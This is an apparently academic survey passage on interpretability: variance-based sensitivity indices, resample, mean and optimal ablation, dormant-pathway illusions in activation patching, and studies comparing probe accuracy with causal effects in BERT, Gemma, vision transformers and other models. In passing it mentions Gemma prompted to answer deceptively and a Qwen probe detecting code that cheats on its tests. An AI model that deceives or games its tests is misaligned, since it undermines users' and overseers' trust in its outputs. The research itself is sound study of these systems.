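Recorded data cannot separate Z from its copy D, and reweighting cannot supply outputs for feature values that never occur in the prompts. A researcher who can edit the activations can avoid both problems by writing a new value into the network partway through a forward pass, running the later layers and recording the new output. To turn the change in output into a share of variance, she also needs a rule for choosing the new value and a number to divide by, both of which have been available in sensitivity analysis since the 1990s.

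### The Sobol total index

Let C stand for everything that the researcher leaves unchanged. The Sobol total index of Z is

T = E[Var(Y|C)] / Var(Y).

Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, describe the numerator as the variance expected to remain when all the other inputs are known. This is the unique share of the previous section, but there the researcher had to estimate it from whatever prompts she had. Here she can create the comparison she needs:

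1. Run the network on a prompt and record Y.
2. Draw a new value Z′ from the distribution of Z, independently of the prompt.
3. Run the network again with Z′ in place of Z and everything in C unchanged, and record the output Y′.
4. Repeat this for many prompts and calculate T = E[(Y − Y′)²] / (2·Var(Y)).

The 2 is there because both outputs vary. When C is fixed, Y and Y′ are independent draws from the same distribution, so the variance of their difference is 2·Var(Y|C).

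Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) present *sensobol*, software with eight estimators of the total index, and credit this one to Jansen. *Estimation and model errors in Gaussian-process-based Sensitivity Analysis of functional outputs* (2025) recommends it because it is efficient in large samples, never negative, and zero if the true index is zero. The estimator needs one extra run per prompt for each feature, but in a language model only the layers after the edit have to run again.

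### Resample ablation performs the redraw

Interpretability researchers call the same procedure resample ablation. They run the network on a second, randomly chosen prompt and paste the value of one component from that run into the run on the first prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, trace the method to early work on sensitivity analysis by Sobol and by Homma and Saltelli.

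If the feature lies along a direction d of length 1, the researcher replaces only that part of the activations:

new H = H + d·(d·(H′ − H)),

where H′ comes from the second prompt and the inner product d·(H′ − H) is a single number.

Resample ablation gives the total index if the feature is independent of everything in C. Step 2 draws Z′ from the overall distribution of Z, while the formula for T requires a draw from the distribution of Z given C. These two distributions are the same only when Z and C are independent.

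In the toy network, H = (Z, W, D) and Y = √0.6·(Z² − 1)/√2 + √0.4·W. Redrawing Z as Z′ changes the output by √0.3·(Z′² − Z²). Z² has variance 2, so the mean squared change is 0.3·(2 + 2) = 1.2. Half of this, divided by Var(Y) = 1, gives a share of 0.6, the same as the correlation ratio of Z. Redrawing D doesn't change Y, because the formula for Y doesn't contain D. In the recorded data, Z and D were identical columns, so each had a unique share of 0.

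| Entries redrawn | Mean squared change in Y | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First entry (Z) | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| D | 0 | 0 |
| First entry and D together | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| W | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| All three | 2 | 1 |

The last row is a useful check for real networks. If the researcher replaces all the final layer's activations at the last position with those from another prompt, Y′ is the output for that prompt. Y′ is independent of Y and has the same variance, so the share must be 1.

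The first entry and D no longer match if only one of them is redrawn, so the independence condition fails even here. This does no harm because the formula for Y doesn't compare them.

### Interactions

Suppose again that Y = ZW, with Z and W independent and standard normal. The first-order share of each feature is 0. But redrawing Z as Z′ changes the output by (Z′ − Z)·W, which has a mean square of 2. Var(Y) is 1, so the total index of Z is 2/2 = 1. The total index of W is also 1.

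Both numbers are right. Someone who knows W but not Z can do no better than predict the average output, which is zero, so all the variance remains. The two indices add up to 2 because each includes the whole interaction. Francom and Nachtsheim give a less extreme example, a model of how metals respond to stress, in which an interaction between two of the ten inputs explains 6% of the output's variance. That 6% is counted in the total index of each of the two inputs.

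A full breakdown of the variance would list every interaction separately, but Puy and colleagues note that a model with 10 inputs already has 1,023 terms. Shapley shares avoid the double counting by dividing each interaction equally among the features involved. For Y = ZW, each feature gets 0.5. When features are independent, a feature's Shapley share always lies between its first-order share and its total index.

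The Pick-Freeze method described earlier keeps Z and redraws everything else, so it measures the first-order share, which is what survives when only the feature is kept. The total index instead measures what is lost when the feature is removed. Studies of circuits, which are small sets of components that together perform a task, usually keep the circuit and ablate the rest of the network, as Pick-Freeze does with a feature. Removing a component can therefore give a very different share from keeping only that component, even if both experiments are done correctly. In the example Y = ZW, removing Z gives 100% and keeping only Z gives 0%.

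### Replacing the feature with a constant

Many studies replace the component with a constant instead of a random draw. Zero ablation sets it to 0, and mean ablation sets it to its average over the prompts. A constant has no variance, so here the mean squared change is divided by Var(Y) rather than twice Var(Y).

Setting the first entry of the toy network to a constant a gives a share of

0.6 + 0.3·(1 − a²)².

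Z has mean 0, so zero ablation and mean ablation are the same, and both give 0.9. At a = 2 the share is 3.3, which is impossible for a true share of variance. The smallest value is 0.6, at a = 1 or a = −1. Zero is not a neutral choice, because the output depends on Z², which has a mean of 1 and a minimum of 0. Mean ablation therefore lowers the output by √0.3 on average, in addition to removing the variation due to Z.

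Li and Janson call these two effects deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes the information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which can make later layers process the prompt as if it were a different prompt, or something unlike any training input. They propose optimal ablation, which sets the component to the constant a* that gives the smallest average loss, where the loss measures how far the ablated model's predictions are from the original model's. The increase in loss caused by an ablation is its loss gap.

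They prove that no replacement chosen independently of the prompt has a smaller gap:

1. Let g(a) be the average loss when the component is set to the constant a.
2. Replace the component with a random value A that is independent of the prompt. Among the runs where A happens to equal a, the prompts have their usual distribution, so the average loss is g(a). The overall loss is therefore the average of g(A).
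3. By definition, g(a) is at least g(a*) for every a, so the average of g(A) is too.

In the toy network with squared error as the loss, the gaps are 0.9 for zero and mean ablation, 1.2 for resample ablation and 0.6 for optimal ablation. Deletion accounts for 0.6 of each gap and spoofing for the rest. Halving the resample-ablation gap removes the spoofing exactly, so someone who only wants the total index of an independent feature doesn't need to search for the optimal constant.

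The best constant can't always eliminate spoofing. For an independent feature and squared error, the gap at any constant a is

E[Var(Y|C)] + E[(E[Y|C] − Y at Z = a)²].

The first term is the numerator of the total index, and the second is zero only if setting Z to a produces the average output for every C. The resample gap is twice the first term, so a share measured by optimal ablation lies between T and 2T. In the film review example, Y = S·(1 + 2Z), where Z is 1 for reviews with an intensifier and 0 for the others, and the total index of the intensifier is 0.2. Setting Z to 0 or to 1 gives a share of 0.4. Setting it to ½, a value it never takes in a review, gives 0.2.

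### Optimal ablation in GPT-2

Li and Janson tested the method on GPT-2 small (2019) using indirect-object identification, in which the model chooses between two names. They replaced the output of each attention head and MLP block in turn with a constant, which they found by gradient descent starting from the mean. For the median component, the gap under optimal ablation was only a small fraction of the gap under the other methods.

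| Ablation method | Optimal gap as a percentage of this method's gap (median component) | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Optimal | 100% | 0.907 |

Counterfactual ablation takes the replacement value from the same sentence with different names, so that little else changes. It is probably the most careful of the older methods, but someone has to design sentence pairs for each task. Optimal ablation doesn't need such pairs, and its ranking of the components was the closest to that of counterfactual ablation.

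With squared error and independent features, the optimal gap can't be less than half the resample gap. A median of 17.7% is therefore a sign that at least one of these conditions failed. Probably both did, because Li and Janson measured the loss as a divergence between next-token distributions, and the components of a network are far from independent. Their percentages therefore can't be converted into shares of variance, but they show that the choice of replacement can change a component's apparent importance by a factor of three to nine.

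The choice of replacement values matters as much for circuits. With circuits of 1,000 connections, setting the rest of the model to optimal constants gave a loss 88% lower than resampling it and 62% lower than mean ablation. A small circuit can appear to explain most of the behaviour or much less of it, depending on which values replace the rest of the model.

This was early work on a small model. Li and Janson acknowledged that their constants might trigger mechanisms that the model does not normally use for the task, though they thought a model was unlikely to have many of them. By the end of 2026, other researchers had examined this possibility in models with up to 7 billion parameters.

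### Correlated features

Intervening on a feature can correct the error that correlation causes in its observed share. In the earlier example, where Y = W and Z has a correlation of 0.6 with W, the observed share of Z was 0.36. Redrawing Z inside the network gives a share of 0, which is correct because Y depends only on W.

If the output depends on both features, however, redrawing Z can give a share above 1 because it breaks the correlation between them. Let Y = Z − W, with the same correlation of 0.6. High values of Z usually occur with high values of W, so the two largely cancel and Var(Y) is only 0.8. Redrawing Z removes this cancellation. The mean squared change is 2, so the share is 2/(2·0.8) = 1.25. Setting Z to its mean, the best constant here, also gives 1.25.

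This network just performs a subtraction. The share exceeds 1 because the numerator includes outputs for combinations that are rare among the prompts, such as a high Z with a low W, whereas the denominator is the variance over ordinary prompts.

Drawing Z′ from its distribution given W would keep the combinations natural. The share would then be 0.64/0.8 = 0.8, the true total index. Researchers studying the importance of input features have tried this, for example by replacing a pixel with one that fits the surrounding patch of the image. Li and Janson explain that it is less helpful inside a network because a neuron's value can usually be recovered almost exactly from the other neurons in its layer, so a draw consistent with them would hardly change the value. In the toy network, the copy D would reduce the first entry's share to 0, as it did with the unique share.

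The researcher has to choose between a redraw that creates unnatural activations and one that assigns a share of zero to any feature with a copy. The first is more useful for locating the computation, provided that the later layers respond sensibly to the new combination of feature values.

### Activations that the network never produces

Redrawing one entry alone can give a misleading share. Suppose the toy network's output were Y + (first entry − D)². The two entries are equal on every real prompt, so the added term would be 0 and the network would behave as before. But redrawing the first entry would now produce a mean squared change of 13.2 and a share of 6.6. Redrawing D would give a share of 6, although D does not affect the output on any real prompt. Redrawing both together, with the same new value, would still give the correct share of 0.6.

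In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant and colleagues (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push activations away from their natural distribution. They call the divergence harmless if, for example, it lies in directions that later layers don't use, and pernicious if it activates hidden pathways. The original toy network is a harmless case, and the version with the extra term is a pernicious one.

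A share of 6.6 is an obvious warning sign, but a dormant pathway can also produce a plausible share. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe how this can happen when a researcher patches a single direction. The direction has to combine two parts of the activations: one that correlates with the feature but doesn't affect the output, and a dormant one that hardly varies on natural inputs but would affect the output if it did.

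The toy network already has the first ingredient, D. The second can be a fourth entry Q that is 0 on every prompt, with the output changed to Y + Q. Replacing D alone has no effect, and neither does replacing Q alone, since Q is 0 on the other prompt too. Patching along the diagonal between them, d = (0, 0, 1, 1)/√2, spreads the difference D′ − D equally over both entries, so Q changes from 0 to (D′ − D)/2 and the output changes by the same amount. The direction's measured share of the output's variance is 0.25, although neither D nor Q has any influence on natural outputs.

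Patching D and Q completely, instead of only the diagonal, leaves the output unchanged, which exposes the error. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose this comparison as a standard check. They prove that if the activations are split into perpendicular parts and each part is patched separately, the changes in output sum to the change from patching everything at once, as long as the output is roughly linear over the size of the change. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together change the output in the opposite direction. In the example, the other diagonal, (0, 0, 1, −1)/√2, changes the output by −(D′ − D)/2, and the two effects cancel.

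The problem is common for directions found by distributed alignment search (DAS), a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces the output expected for the second prompt. On film reviews in Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a single trained direction in the final activations moved the output three times as far as replacing the entire input did. Across six small models, the factor ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. Tanyel and Ayvaz attribute most of the excess to the training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. When they instead trained the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input, the excess largely disappeared across fourteen models.

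A variance share would magnify such an error because it is based on squared changes. Tripling every change in the output multiplies the share by nine. Optimal ablation has the opposite bias because it is trained to minimise the effect, so a surprisingly small gap is as suspect as a surprisingly large one.

### How often hidden pathways matter

Makelov and colleagues showed that the illusion is possible, and Wu and colleagues replied by disputing how often it occurs in practice. The question is hard to settle by experiment because nobody knows which interventions on a real network succeed for the right reason. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, avoided this problem by planting hidden pathways in four pretrained language models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. The pathways were inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to unnatural activations. Switching them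 off after a successful intervention showed whether the success had depended on them.

On a task about choosing "he" or "she", using the edited activations' distance from the nearest natural ones as a warning sign identified false successes worse than guessing, with an AUROC of 0.21 to 0.46. Interventions that worked through a planted pathway were often closer to natural activations than genuine interventions were.

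A test on the later layers did better. Liu and Chen restricted each later neuron to its range in natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The AUROC was 0.82–1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it fell to 0.39–0.70 on the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural.

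DAS readily found the planted pathways. When it was trained with the more visible kinds of pathway present, 81 to 100% of its successes on the pronoun task came mostly from those pathways. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons with activations outside their natural range. In Qwen2.5-7B, however, when Liu and Chen barred DAS from the directions most likely to carry the real signal, about 30% of its remaining successes on subject–verb agreement depended on such neurons.

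These results support Wu and colleagues on ordinary patching, at least as far as the test can detect the problem, but support Makelov and colleagues on optimised directions. If a direction is fixed in advance, for example as a difference of averages, there is no training procedure that could search for a dormant pathway.

### Later layers that compensate

An ablation can also have too small an effect if later layers get the same information elsewhere and partly restore the output. Researchers call this self-repair, and Liu and Chen mention it as a complication for any method of reasoning about effects further downstream.

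Suppose the toy network normally computed its output from the first entry but switched to D whenever the first entry was exactly 0. Zero ablation and mean ablation would then have no effect, although the network uses the first entry on almost every prompt. The best constant would also be 0, so optimal ablation would give the same misleading answer. Redrawing the first entry would still give 0.6, because a random draw is almost never exactly 0.

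A backup could respond to random values too, for instance by using D whenever the two entries disagreed. Every ablation of the first entry alone would then give a share of 0. Redrawing D, alone or together with the first entry, would reveal the 0.6. So a small effect from a single component is weak evidence that the network doesn't use the feature, unless the researcher has ablated the likely backups together with it.

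Training can make such redundancy more common. Li and Janson consider training a network with dropout, which switches off random components at each step, so that the network learns to treat a zero as missing information. Zero ablation would then cause less spoofing. But dropout also encourages the network to spread each computation over many components, so removing any one of them has less effect.

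### Nonlinear features and alignment maps

So far, changing a feature has meant changing an entry or a direction of H. If the network represents a feature nonlinearly, the researcher needs a nonlinear map φ that converts the activations into new coordinates, one of which is the feature. She replaces only this coordinate with its value from another prompt, then applies the inverse of φ to recover activations. The usual score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the fraction of pairs of prompts for which the network then gives the answer that a hypothesised algorithm predicts.

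In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter and colleagues prove that, with no restriction on φ, any algorithm that solves the task can fit any network that solves it perfectly. The theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for texts.
- At every layer, different inputs give different activations.
- At every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
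- The steps of the algorithm can be matched to the layers in order.
- The network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions explain most of the result. Since the activations identify the input, φ can assign to each vector the intermediate value the algorithm would compute for that input. After the swap, φ's inverse maps a new combination of coordinates back to activations. φ can be defined so that the resulting vector produces the required answer, because at least one such vector exists.

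The practical results were nearly as strong. Complex nonlinear maps fitted even language models that couldn't do the task. On a small network with random weights, they also reached over 80% accuracy for an algorithm that checks whether two pairs of objects are both "same" or both "different".

A variance share has the same weakness. Take a network with H = (Z, W) and Y = W, where Z and W are independent and standard normal. The network doesn't use Z. Now define new coordinates,

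φ(H) = (Z, V), with V = W·sign(Z),

where sign(Z) is 1 if Z is at least 0 and −1 otherwise. V is also standard normal and independent of Z. In these coordinates the output is Y = V·sign(Z). Redrawing Z while holding V fixed reverses the sign of Y half of the time. The mean squared change is ½·4 = 2, and the total index is 1. An unused feature appears to explain all of the output's variance.

The usual checks don't catch this error. The feature is independent of what the researcher holds fixed, the edited activations have exactly the natural distribution, and the share doesn't exceed 1. The error comes from choosing to hold V fixed. When the sign of Z changes, the map has to reverse W to keep V constant, and reversing W produces the whole effect.

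The first of two main answers to the theorem comes from Sutter and colleagues themselves, who note that it only proves that a suitable map exists. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can learn the map from limited data or that the map will work on new inputs. In one experiment, they trained the map on some names and tested it on others, and accuracy was low. Testing on new kinds of input is therefore a good way to detect maps that have memorised their training examples, but it wouldn't detect the map with V, which works for every possible input.

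Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give the second answer, a philosophical one, in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They accept that a network implements an algorithm in a minimal sense whenever some map makes the two match, but they deny that every such match is a good explanation. Besides explaining a fixed list of outputs from one network, researchers almost always want to predict what the network will do with unfamiliar inputs or after further training, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. For example, if a network really compares two pairs of objects, the same internal variable should work when the objects are arrows instead of faces. Geiger and colleagues think this may partly justify linear maps, although some networks may need other kinds.

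This is a reasonable position on explanation, but it leaves the variance share undefined until someone chooses the map. The same network, prompts and feature gave a share of 0 with the original coordinates and 1 with V. A researcher who uses a nonlinear map should therefore fix the family of maps beforehand, as with V-information, and check what each edit does to the original activations. In the example, changing the entry for Z has no effect by itself, and the output changes only when the map edits the entry for W.

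## Experiments that compare probe scores with causal effects

Several teams have trained a probe for a feature and then edited the same feature in the same network. Most measured the effect as a change in accuracy or as the fraction of answers that flipped, rather than as a share of variance. But some of these teams recorded nearly everything needed to compute that share.

### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) began this kind of comparison in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear classifier to predict a grammatical property from BERT's final activations, then projected the classifier's direction out of the activations. They repeated this with new classifiers until none clearly beat always guessing the most common label. They then used BERT to predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

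| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal | Same number of random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 11% | 76% | 738 | 7% | 12% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13% | 90% | 585 | 12% | 56% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 32% | 92% | 264 | 62% | 90% |
| Type of named entity | 86% | 94% | 133 | 83% | 93% |
| Start of a phrase | 59% | 85% | 36 | 94% | 94% |
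| End of a phrase | 59% | 83% | 22 | 94% | 94% |

Word accuracy was 94% before any removal. Phrase boundaries show the clearest mismatch between probe score and causal effect. The probe was about 25 points more accurate than always guessing the most common label, but removing phrase boundaries didn't lower word accuracy. The result for grammatical relations is hard to interpret, because removing 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions at random lowered word accuracy almost as much.

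Elazar and colleagues also reported that probe accuracy did not correlate with importance across the six properties (p = 0.87). This is weak evidence that the two are unrelated, because with six properties a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant. If we subtract the accuracy of guessing the most common label from each probe's accuracy, the rank correlation with the loss in word accuracy is 0.77. The experiment does show that a decodable property can be unimportant.

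Even the result for phrase boundaries depends on the task. BERT learned by predicting hidden words, and when Elazar and colleagues hid the word to be predicted, removing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, compared with 0.4 for removing random directions.

Computing a generalised R-squared would have required recording one number for the output at each word, such as the log-probability of the correct word, along with the classifier's score. The R-squared for phrase boundaries would probably have been above zero, because some words that often start phrases, such as "the", are also easy to predict. That would have suggested that BERT's final layer uses information about phrase boundaries, even though removing this information did no harm.

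### A True/False probe on Gemma

*Decodability is Not Causality* applies the comparison to individual features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). The model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, had to judge whether factual statements were true, under an instruction to answer deceptively. The statements covered six topics, such as cities, inventors and chemical symbols, and included negated versions. The output variable was

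Y = logit("True") − logit("False").

The probe was a direction for truth at layer 20, which separated true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.98. The SAE had 16,384 features, each with an activation fᵢ and a direction dᵢ, so the probe's readout was approximately

w·H ≈ Σ fᵢ·(w·dᵢ).

The researchers ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, the weight the probe gives to the feature. The gradient ranking used the average size of the gradient of Y with respect to fᵢ, which measures how much a small change in the feature would change the output. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. By chance they would have shared about 0.02 and 2.4, so the rankings are related, but only weakly, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

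They then removed sets of features by subtracting fᵢ·dᵢ from the activations. Removing 16 features that were high in both rankings flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and removing 54 flipped it on 27%. Removing an equal number of features that were high only in the probe ranking flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. By contrast, the probe's readout shifted more when the probe-only features were removed (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). Every answer was still "True" or "False", so the flips did not come from garbled output.

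The order was the same on held-out statements, although the gap was smaller: 12.2% for shared features, 8.5% for probe-only features and 1.0% for random ones. Removing 96 shared features gave the highest flip rate, 31%. Removing all 126 gave only 10%, because the lowest-ranked ones pushed the output in the other direction.

### Weighting features by their activity

A feature with a large probe weight can still contribute almost nothing to the readout if it is rarely active. The researchers therefore trained a sparse mask, which accounts for both weight and activity, to find the features that contribute most to the readout on real statements. Only 3 of the mask's top 16 features were among the 16 with the largest weights.

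| Set of 16 features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's readout |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the readout | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Largest probe weights | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Largest gradients | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1% of the answers, hardly more than removing the 16 features chosen by the mask. The direction therefore affects the output, but the weights alone don't reliably show which features are responsible. The set that shifted the readout most also flipped the most answers, and the rank correlation between readout shift and answers flipped is 0.7. *Decodability is Not Causality* describes the shift in readout as running opposite to behaviour, which is true of the second and third rows but not of the table as a whole.

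The weights are also unreliable because they depend on how strongly the probe is regularised. A logistic probe was at least 98% accurate on its training data at every strength of regularisation, but its 30 most heavily weighted features changed almost completely between the weakest and the strongest setting. The researchers therefore left the logistic probe out of the main experiment.

### Flip rates and shares of variance

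A flip rate can be high even if the removed features explain none of the variance in Y. An ablation that lowered Y by exactly 1 on every statement would flip every answer with a Y between 0 and 1 but leave the variance of Y unchanged. Something like this may have happened in Gemma, where removing 16 shared features changed the answer from "True" to "False" on 86 of 800 statements and from "False" to "True" on only 4.

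The flip rate also depends on how confident the model was before the edit. The rate was 24% for translations and 0% for animal classes, possibly because the model's preference on animal classes was too strong for a small edit to reverse.

The experiment already computed Y before and after each edit, so it could give an interventional share if the researchers used resample ablation instead of removing the features.

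An observed share would need only fᵢ and Y from unedited runs. It would be zero for a feature that is never active, so it would avoid the main error of the probe weights. But it could be high for a feature that merely tends to occur with true statements. The correlation ratio would be a better choice than A, because most SAE features are rarely active and A has a low maximum for rare features. Nobody has yet compared a ranking of features by observed share with the flip rates.

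These results come from one model, one layer, one SAE and one main probe. The researchers also tried a probe in Qwen3-8B for code that cheats on its tests, but the SAE's reconstruction preserved only 26% of that probe's signal. Removing SAE features flipped about a third of the probe's predictions on the reconstructed activations but almost none on the real ones. An SAE can't show which features a probe depends on if most of the probe's signal is in the reconstruction error.

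### Counting in a vision transformer

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) found mismatches between probe scores and causal effects in both directions within one network. They fine-tuned a 12-layer vision transformer to count between 1 and 10 black shapes on a grid until it made no errors. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and keeps an activation vector for each patch, plus an extra vector called the CLS token, from which it computes its answer.

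The causal test copied activations between an image with two objects and the same image with one object removed, and measured the difference between the logits for "2" and "1". The probes were linear classifiers trained to predict the exact count from an object patch or from the CLS token.

| Activations | Probe accuracy, middle layers | Effect of copying, middle layers | Probe accuracy, final layers | Effect of copying, final layers |
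|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Low but rising | Flips the answer | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token | Above 90% | None | Above 90% | Flips the answer |

The most surprising result came from object patches in the middle layers. Huang and Chang copied the patch of an object that appeared in both images, so the copy did not add or remove an object. The model's answer still changed to the count for the image the patch came from. By the middle layers, the patch must have contained some information about the rest of the image.

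The low probe accuracy may understate this information. The probe classified images into ten possible counts, so an answer of 6 for an image with 7 objects counted as just as wrong as an answer of 1. Scoring a probe by R-squared would have given credit for near misses. The copied patches also seem to have contained only a rough count. Copying a patch from a four-object image into a one-object image raised the model's answer only to 2.

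The two cases without an effect need different explanations. After the last attention layer, no information can move from an object patch to the CLS token, so the patch can't affect the answer, even if a probe can decode a lot from it. In the middle layers, the network is probably still adding information from the object patches to the CLS token, as Huang and Chang suggest. If so, copying the CLS token alone would have little effect because later layers would correct it. Copying it together with the object patches would test this explanation.

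A generalised R-squared between the probe's readout and the network's answer would not have helped, because the network's answer equals the true count on every image. A readout that predicts the count therefore predicts the answer equally well, and the measure would rank the final object patches near the top. It could add information only if the answer were replaced by a finer output, such as a logit difference, and the comparison were made among images with the same count. That would require the logits and the readout for every image, whereas Huang and Chang ran the copying experiments on 20 pairs.

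### Parent concepts in four language models

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Ito and colleagues (2026) studied relations such as Tokyo being part of Japan. For each parent concept, such as Japan, they derived a direction in the activations of its members. The accuracy score is the fraction of items for which the correct parent's direction has the largest inner product with the activations. For the causal score, they subtracted the original parent's direction and added another parent's direction at every layer. The edit counted as a success if the model then gave the new parent a higher probability than the original.

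They fitted the method on some branches of each hierarchy and tested it on others, for example on Asia and Africa after fitting on the other continents. The averages below cover five domains: locations, research topics, people, organisations and organisms.

| Model | Accuracy, average | Successful edits, average | Accuracy, organisms | Successful edits, organisms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.65 |
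| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.78 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B had similar accuracy on organisms, but edits succeeded more than four times as often in Llama. Across all 20 combinations of model and domain, the correlation between accuracy and successful edits is 0.62. It falls to 0.14 without research topics, which scored low on both.

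The controls support both measurements. Shuffling the parent labels reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in all four models. In Llama 3.1 8B, edits along random directions of the same length succeeded in 0.1% of cases, compared with 56% for the real directions. When the researchers derived the directions from one domain and tested them on another, accuracy often remained fairly high, but edits succeeded much less often, and for some pairs of domains almost never. This suggests the decoder relied partly on cues shared between domains, while the edits needed directions specific to each domain.

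*Language Unalignability* (2026) proposes combining such results into a single gap, the probe's accuracy above chance minus a normalised intervention effect. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, the gap would be nearly 0.7. But the intervention effect depends on the strength of the edit, so a stronger edit might close part of the gap without changing what the model normally does. The two terms also measure different things, even though both lie between 0 and 1, so a gap of zero doesn't mean that the model uses all the information a probe can decode.

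A generalised R-squared would probably have missed the difference between the models. Sakata and colleagues kept only the items for which the model chose the correct parent in a multiple-choice test. On these items the model's answers are the correct parents, so the readout would predict both about equally well. Comparing items with the same parent would be more informative, because it would show whether a weaker readout goes with a weaker preference. This comparison would require the inner products with both parents' directions and the log-probabilities of both names, all from unedited runs.

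### Causal questions that models answer wrongly

A score can distinguish a probe that predicts the correct answer from one that predicts the model's answer only if the two answers differ on some items. To get such items, *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) used 80 questions in which the prompt contradicts common sense, for example by describing a world where smoking prevents lung cancer. A linear probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the answer that the prompt supports with at least 0.969 accuracy in all eight models. The models' own Yes/No answers were right only 35% to 53% of the time.

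One experiment tested the causal role of the decoded information at layer 27 of Qwen2.5-7B. It used 30 pairs of prompts that asked about a cause and its effect in opposite orders. Projecting out the main direction in which the activations differed reduced the divergence between the model's next-token predictions for the two prompts by 96%. Projecting out a similar direction from nonsense questions reduced it by 32%, and projecting out a random direction had no effect.

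Removing the direction in which two sets of activations differ most tends to make the outputs more alike, whatever the direction represents, so the 96% fall in divergence is not strong evidence that this direction represents the decoded answer. LEACE, which removes the linearly readable information about a label, reduced the divergence by only 22%. This suggests that much of the direction's effect came from something other than the decoded answer. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their label was partly confounded with the format of the question.

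Changing the activations along this direction by up to two standard deviations changed the accuracy of the Yes/No answers by at most 0.025. Replacing the entire activation vector at layer 27 with one from a matching ordinary question corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. But that layer is at or near the end of this model, so the replacement largely substitutes the other question's answer and provides little evidence about the direction itself.

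A generalised R-squared between the probe's readout and the Yes/No choice would have been a better measure than the probe score. The correct answer was "Yes" for 47.5% of the questions, so an output accuracy of about 0.5 means that the choice was almost unrelated to the correct answer. The nearly perfect readout would therefore explain almost none of the variance in the choice. An accuracy of 0.35 corresponds to a correlation of about −0.3 between the choice and the correct answer, or an R-squared of 0.09. R-squared has no sign, so a researcher would also have to check the direction of the relationship to notice that the model tends to be wrong.

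The log-odds of "Yes" might track the correct answer even when the model's choice does not. For example, a model with log-odds of −3 whenever "Yes" is correct and −5 whenever "No" is correct would always answer "No" and be right about half of the time, but the correct answer would explain all the variance in its log-odds. Its errors would come from a simple bias toward "No". Ding and Zhang found that recalibrating the probabilities hardly helped, which is evidence against this explanation.

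Anyone can check this, because the probe's logit and the Yes/No probabilities for every question are public. But with only 80 questions per model, a linear R-squared below about 0.05 would be indistinguishable from zero. The result would also apply only to this Yes/No format. When Qwen2.5-7B instead chose between two options labelled A and B, one for each direction of cause and effect, its score rose from 0.263 to 0.988.

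### A case where probing and intervention agree

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, report a case in which the layer that decoded best was also the most causally important. They studied models that process both images and text. For Chameleon-7B, they defined an axis as the difference between the average text-token embedding and the average image-token embedding. They gave the model text-only tasks and removed the activations' component along this axis, one layer at a time.

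At layer 5, a probe that used only the position along the axis distinguished navigation questions from Boolean logic questions with an accuracy of 1.000. Removing the axis at that layer also had a larger effect than removing it at any other single layer. It lowered the model's accuracy by 27.6 points on navigation and raised it by 5.6 points on Boolean logic. In two other cases in the same study, the probe score and the causal effect did not match.

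| Model and layer | Probe accuracy along the axis | Comparison with random directions | Effect of removing the axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon-7B, layer 5 | 1.000 | At most about 1 standard deviation above | Navigation −27.6 points |
| BAGEL, image-understanding path, layer 27 | 0.729 | 2.65 standard deviations above | No significant selective effect |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, layer 8 | 0.540 | Below their average of 0.825 | Coloured objects −75.7 points |

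In Chameleon, the probe score and the causal effect agree less closely than the perfect probe score suggests. The two tasks use such different words that random directions also distinguished them well. Probe accuracy also averaged 0.98 in layers 7 to 15, so it did not single out layer 5. The evidence for a mismatch in Qwen3-VL-8B has a different weakness. The probe distinguished navigation from Boolean logic, but the large effect was on questions about coloured objects, and navigation hardly changed.

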